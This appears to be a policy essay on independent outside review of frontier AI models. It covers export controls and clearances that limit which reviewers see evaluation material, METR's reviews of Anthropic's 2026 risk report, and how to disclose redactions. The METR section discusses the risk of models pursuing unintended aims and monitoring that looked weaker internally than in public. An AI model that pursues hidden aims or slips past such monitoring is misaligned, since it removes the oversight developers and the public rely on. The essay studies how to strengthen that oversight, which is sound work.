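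In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for international AI regulation. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". He wants countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. The compact's subjects would include human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

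The Compact is still a proposal, so it gives UK AISI no new right to test a model. A commitment to independent checks could help if it covered access, for example by asking governments not to delay an allied tester by more than an agreed number of days. Without a commitment on access, every country could endorse independent checks and still insist on testing first.

Choosing the G20 will also affect what countries can share. Its members include China and Russia, and the United States will not readily license weapons-related test material to either. A G20 agreement is therefore more likely to cover incident reports, testing methods and conclusions than secret questions or unreleased models. Britain would still have to negotiate access to such questions and models with the United States and the developers. Singapore, which led the ten-language exercise, isn't a G20 member.

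## Choosing a panel and reporting what it could not see

An international agreement on access could take years, but a company about to release a model has to choose its reviewers now. The hypothetical case below uses real rules.

### An invented panel of twelve

A company in California wants outside experts to review a package with five parts:

- a paper that it intends to publish in full
- transcripts in which its new model answers biology questions, some of them with controlled technology
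- the 20,000 chat logs from the data-protection example
- access to the model, which the company hasn't released
- a classified annex, in which a US agency describes how the model did on secret biology questions

Twelve people have agreed to take part. Four are US citizens, two with security clearances. Two Britons, a Canadian, a German, an Indian and a Brazilian work in the United States on temporary visas. One Chinese citizen lives in Boston with a green card, and another lives and works in Beijing.

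The answer depends on these assumptions:

1. None of the twelve is on a sanctions list or works for a listed organisation, and the foreign reviewers have no second citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere.
2. A journal has appointed the twelve to review the paper. If the company had hired them itself, it would be safer to post the paper online first.
3. The transcripts contain no military data, and the EAR let nationals of Australia Group countries read them without a licence. Britain, Canada, Germany and India are members. Brazil and China are not.
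4. The company has a lawful basis for using the chats, has removed names and IP addresses, and has signed standard clauses with the reviewers in the United States. It has shown the reviewer in Beijing no other Americans' data this year.
5. Reviewers question the model about biology over a network. Its answers are as sensitive as the transcripts, and no government order covers the model.
6. The annex is closed to foreign nationals, and the agency agrees that both cleared reviewers need to read it.

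| Reviewer | Paper | Biology transcripts | Chat logs | Unreleased model | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cleared US citizens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 other US citizens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs clearance |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 Britons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canadian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| German | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
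| Indian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazilian | Yes | Needs licence | Yes | Needs licence | No |
| Chinese citizen in Beijing | Yes | Needs licence | American logs only | Needs licence | No |
| Number who can start now | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Number who need permission first | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Number who can't see all of it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Ten of the twelve can read every unclassified part of the package today, but only the two cleared Americans can also read the classified annex.

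The Chinese citizen in Boston needs no licence to see the transcripts, but the Brazilian does. Sorting the twelve by passport and general impressions of friendly countries would wrongly exclude the first and admit the second. The reviewer in Beijing also has to follow Chinese law when sending comments back.

Small differences in the assumptions change the numbers a lot. If five of the transcripts contained military data, only the four US citizens and the green-card holder could read them without the State Department's approval. An order like the one of June 2026 would limit access to the model to the same five people. But if the Brazilian had recently become a Portuguese citizen, the EAR would treat the release as one to Portugal, which is in the Australia Group, and the company wouldn't need a licence.

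Counting reviewers also doesn't show what expertise they have. Suppose three of the twelve are biologists: one of the Americans without clearance, one of the Britons, and the Brazilian, who is the only virologist. The two cleared Americans are a statistician and a security engineer. The reviewer in Beijing is the only specialist in automated graders.

Ten of the twelve reviewers can then read the transcripts, but the only virologist is one of the two who can't. The annex is a bigger problem, because it describes a biology test and no biologist can read it. The statistician can judge whether the agency asked enough questions, but not whether they were the right ones. A company should therefore list the skills needed to review each part before it counts the remaining reviewers.

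### A three-week review and a five-week licence

Suppose the Brazilian's licence takes five weeks, in line with the "month or more" that Bloomfield and colleagues estimate, and the review lasts three:

| When the company applies | When the licence arrives | Time left for the Brazilian |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the review | Two weeks after the review ends | None |
| Three weeks before the review | End of the second week | One week |
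| Five weeks before the review | First day | Three weeks |

"A month or more" has no upper limit, so applying eight weeks ahead would be more sensible than five. That means choosing the virologist before the model is finished, and perhaps before anyone knows what the model can do.

If the licence arrives late, the company can still ask the Brazilian reviewer for a short addendum, and it should promise in advance to publish it. The worst response would be to drop the virus questions so that the remaining reviewers can cover everything. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that companies under pressure may narrow their biosecurity tests, which would make the panel look complete only because it had less to check.

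### Getting reviewers back

Splitting the package helps most. If the company makes the annex a separate review, not every reviewer has to be able to read everything, and ten people can start on the other four parts. The company can split those parts further, so that the Brazilian reviewer reads the transcripts that contain no listed technology and the reviewer in Beijing reads the American chats.

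The drawback is that only the cleared reviewers can compare the annex with the rest. If the model was much stronger in the agency's test than it appears in the company's own transcripts, the other ten reviewers won't know there is a discrepancy to explain.

Changing the access method only partly helps the Brazilian and the reviewer in Beijing. Both could read transcripts with the controlled passages removed, and both could question the model if a specialist checked each answer first. The reviewer in Beijing could also receive error rates for the European chats from an enclave in Dublin. Neither would see the most dangerous biological answers, which the company most needed a virologist to read.

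With an early licence, the Brazilian reviewer could probably take part fully. The company could also apply for a licence for the reviewer in Beijing, but US officials seem unlikely to approve sending controlled pathogen technology to China. The two other Americans could also read the annex if an agency sponsored them for clearances months in advance.

| Remedy | Reviewers restored | What they can now see |
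|---|---|---|
| Split off the annex | 8 | All four unclassified parts |
| Change the access method | 2, in part | Redacted transcripts and checked answers from the model |
| Apply early for licences | 1, or 2 if the government approves the transfer to China | All the transcripts and the model's answers |
| Apply early for clearances | 2 | The annex |

The numbers can't be added together because the Brazilian counts under two remedies. With all four remedies, eleven people could read every unclassified part in full, and four could read the annex.

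Getting a licence is one of the best things the company can do for the panel's expertise because it would add the virologist, even though it means waiting five weeks for one person. Expertise also matters for the clearances, since one of the two Americans is a biologist and no biologist is reviewing the annex. If the agency will sponsor only one person, it should be the biologist.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

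The invented case shows who loses access, but not whether the missing material would have changed anyone's mind. The best recent example for judging this is METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because METR could read passages that the public couldn't.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"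 and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples in the internal version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A public appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models, including automated checks after the fact and classifiers that block some actions. Public readers could therefore learn how the system was meant to work without seeing the examples that worried METR.

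The withheld examples didn't reverse METR's verdict, but they weakened one of the reasons for it. This matters for the next model because risk that is kept low by good monitoring may stay low as models improve, whereas a finding that relies on models not being able to do much harm yet could be out of date within months.

Public readers couldn't check whether the examples were typical or whether METR had interpreted them correctly. They also had to trust the process, because Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions during its check before publication.

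In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another section of the same report, on whether AI was speeding up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, though it also described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

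Both wordings are accurate, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and a reader of the public version could easily have assumed a figure like 1.3.

The evidence for METR's broader study of the subject was even harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A few more readers would be most useful for ambiguous evidence like this, but almost nobody outside the two organisations could read it.

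The terms of access had changed between the two reviews. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Even without a veto, the company removed most of the evidence through the November redactions.

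Anthropic chose to make these cuts, whereas the panel of twelve lost material mostly because of the law. The effect on a public reader is similar, but Anthropic could restore what it cut at any time.

### Do narrower panels miss more?

Limiting a panel by nationality or clearance probably changes what it finds, but there is little direct evidence. No published study seems to have given the same AI evaluation to a restricted panel and an unrestricted one and compared their findings.

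Research on ordinary peer review gives a reason to expect a larger panel to catch more errors. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors planted in a paper. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, two reviewers would catch about half of the errors and ten would catch about 97%. On that calculation, the two people who can read the whole package would be a much weaker panel than the ten who can read four parts of it.

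Real reviewers aren't independent, so the true gap is smaller. People with the same training tend to miss the same things, and a tenth security engineer adds much less than a first virologist. The calculation also doesn't measure the effect of nationality. Ten Americans with the right mix of skills might do as well as ten people from six countries.

Bloomfield and colleagues support their case against having only Americans run biological tests with a paper in *Science* by experts at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. The experts exposed, and helped to fix, ways of using AI to evade the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The paper is good evidence that foreign experts find important flaws, but it doesn't show that an American team would have missed these.

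In METR's reviews, people who saw more of the report judged the monitoring differently from those who saw less, but nobody compared a broad panel with a narrow one. The reviews do suggest that deeper access can partly make up for having fewer reviewers. Two reviewers who can read everything may notice a contradiction between the annex and the transcripts that ten reviewers with less access could not find.

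A proper experiment would plant mistakes in a package and give it to two panels of equal size, one open to anyone and one limited to US citizens. It would need many packages, because if the open panel found 14 of 20 planted mistakes and the restricted one found 11, the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2021, NeurIPS saw how much luck affects review when it sent 882 papers to two separate committees from the same pool and they disagreed on whether to accept about 23% of them.

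Developers could get a rougher answer from records they already have. A company could go through its last ten reviews, list every problem that led to a change, and mark the ones that only a foreign reviewer raised. An all-American panel might be a tolerable fallback if there were 3 such problems out of 60, but it would be hard to defend if there were 20. The company should also consider how serious the problems were, because missing one route to a dangerous pathogen matters more than missing many errors in a bar chart.

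### What to disclose

Since nobody can say in general how much a narrower panel misses, each review has to show what its own panel lacked. The report should answer five questions:

1. Which parts did the company withhold, and from how many reviewers?
2. Was the reason a law, a government request, a contract or the company's own decision?
3. Who couldn't take part?
4. What expertise did the panel lose?
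5. Which conclusions might change if someone with that expertise saw the material?

Suppose the company in the invented case split off the annex but applied too late for the Brazilian's licence. It also cut two pages on how it trained the model's safeguards, for commercial reasons. Its disclosure could look like this:

| Part withheld | Reason | Who couldn't see it | Expertise lost | Conclusion affected |
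|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled passages in the transcripts and the model's answers | EAR; the company applied for a licence too late | 2 of 12 | The only virologist | Whether the model's advice on viruses would work |
| European chat logs | EU data-protection law | 1 of 12 | The only specialist in automated graders | How accurate the grader is for European users |
| Classified annex | US secrecy law | 10 of 12 | All three biologists | Whether the agency asked the right questions |
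| Two pages on training the safeguards | Company's decision | All 12 | The whole panel's | Whether the safeguards would survive further training |

The reason needs to be specific. Writing only "export controls" would hide that the company could have included its virologist if it had applied two months earlier.

The panel's verdict should then match the table. For example, it could say, "Ten reviewers read all the unclassified material except two pages that the company withheld, and found no serious problems. No virologist read the controlled answers, and no biologist read the classified test." Reporting this as "Twelve independent experts found no serious problems" would be badly misleading.

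It is better to describe the people who were missing by number and expertise than by nationality, because "the Brazilian virologist" identifies a specific person in a group of twelve.

A short statement is enough when the redactions didn't affect the panel's conclusions. In its report on four companies' models, METR wrote that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". A panel can write this only if it has read the redacted text, so the ten reviewers without access to the annex can't say whether it matters.

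The report should also state who could edit or block it and whether they did, as METR's reviews do. Readers should know if the company had that power, even though the panel's findings may still be right.

A cut is hardest to report when the panel can't describe it without revealing the secret, as METR found with some of the November redactions. In that case, an outsider who has read the missing text can at least judge whether the company was right to remove it. Anthropic (2025) asked METR to do this for its pilot risk report, and METR (2026) also judged the removal of five passages from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 report.

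Anthropic gives two reasons for such cuts in its report on Claude Mythos Preview: the text could help people misuse a model, or it would reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". An outside reader is most useful for checking cuts made for the second reason, because a company is badly placed to judge the public benefit of information that might embarrass it.
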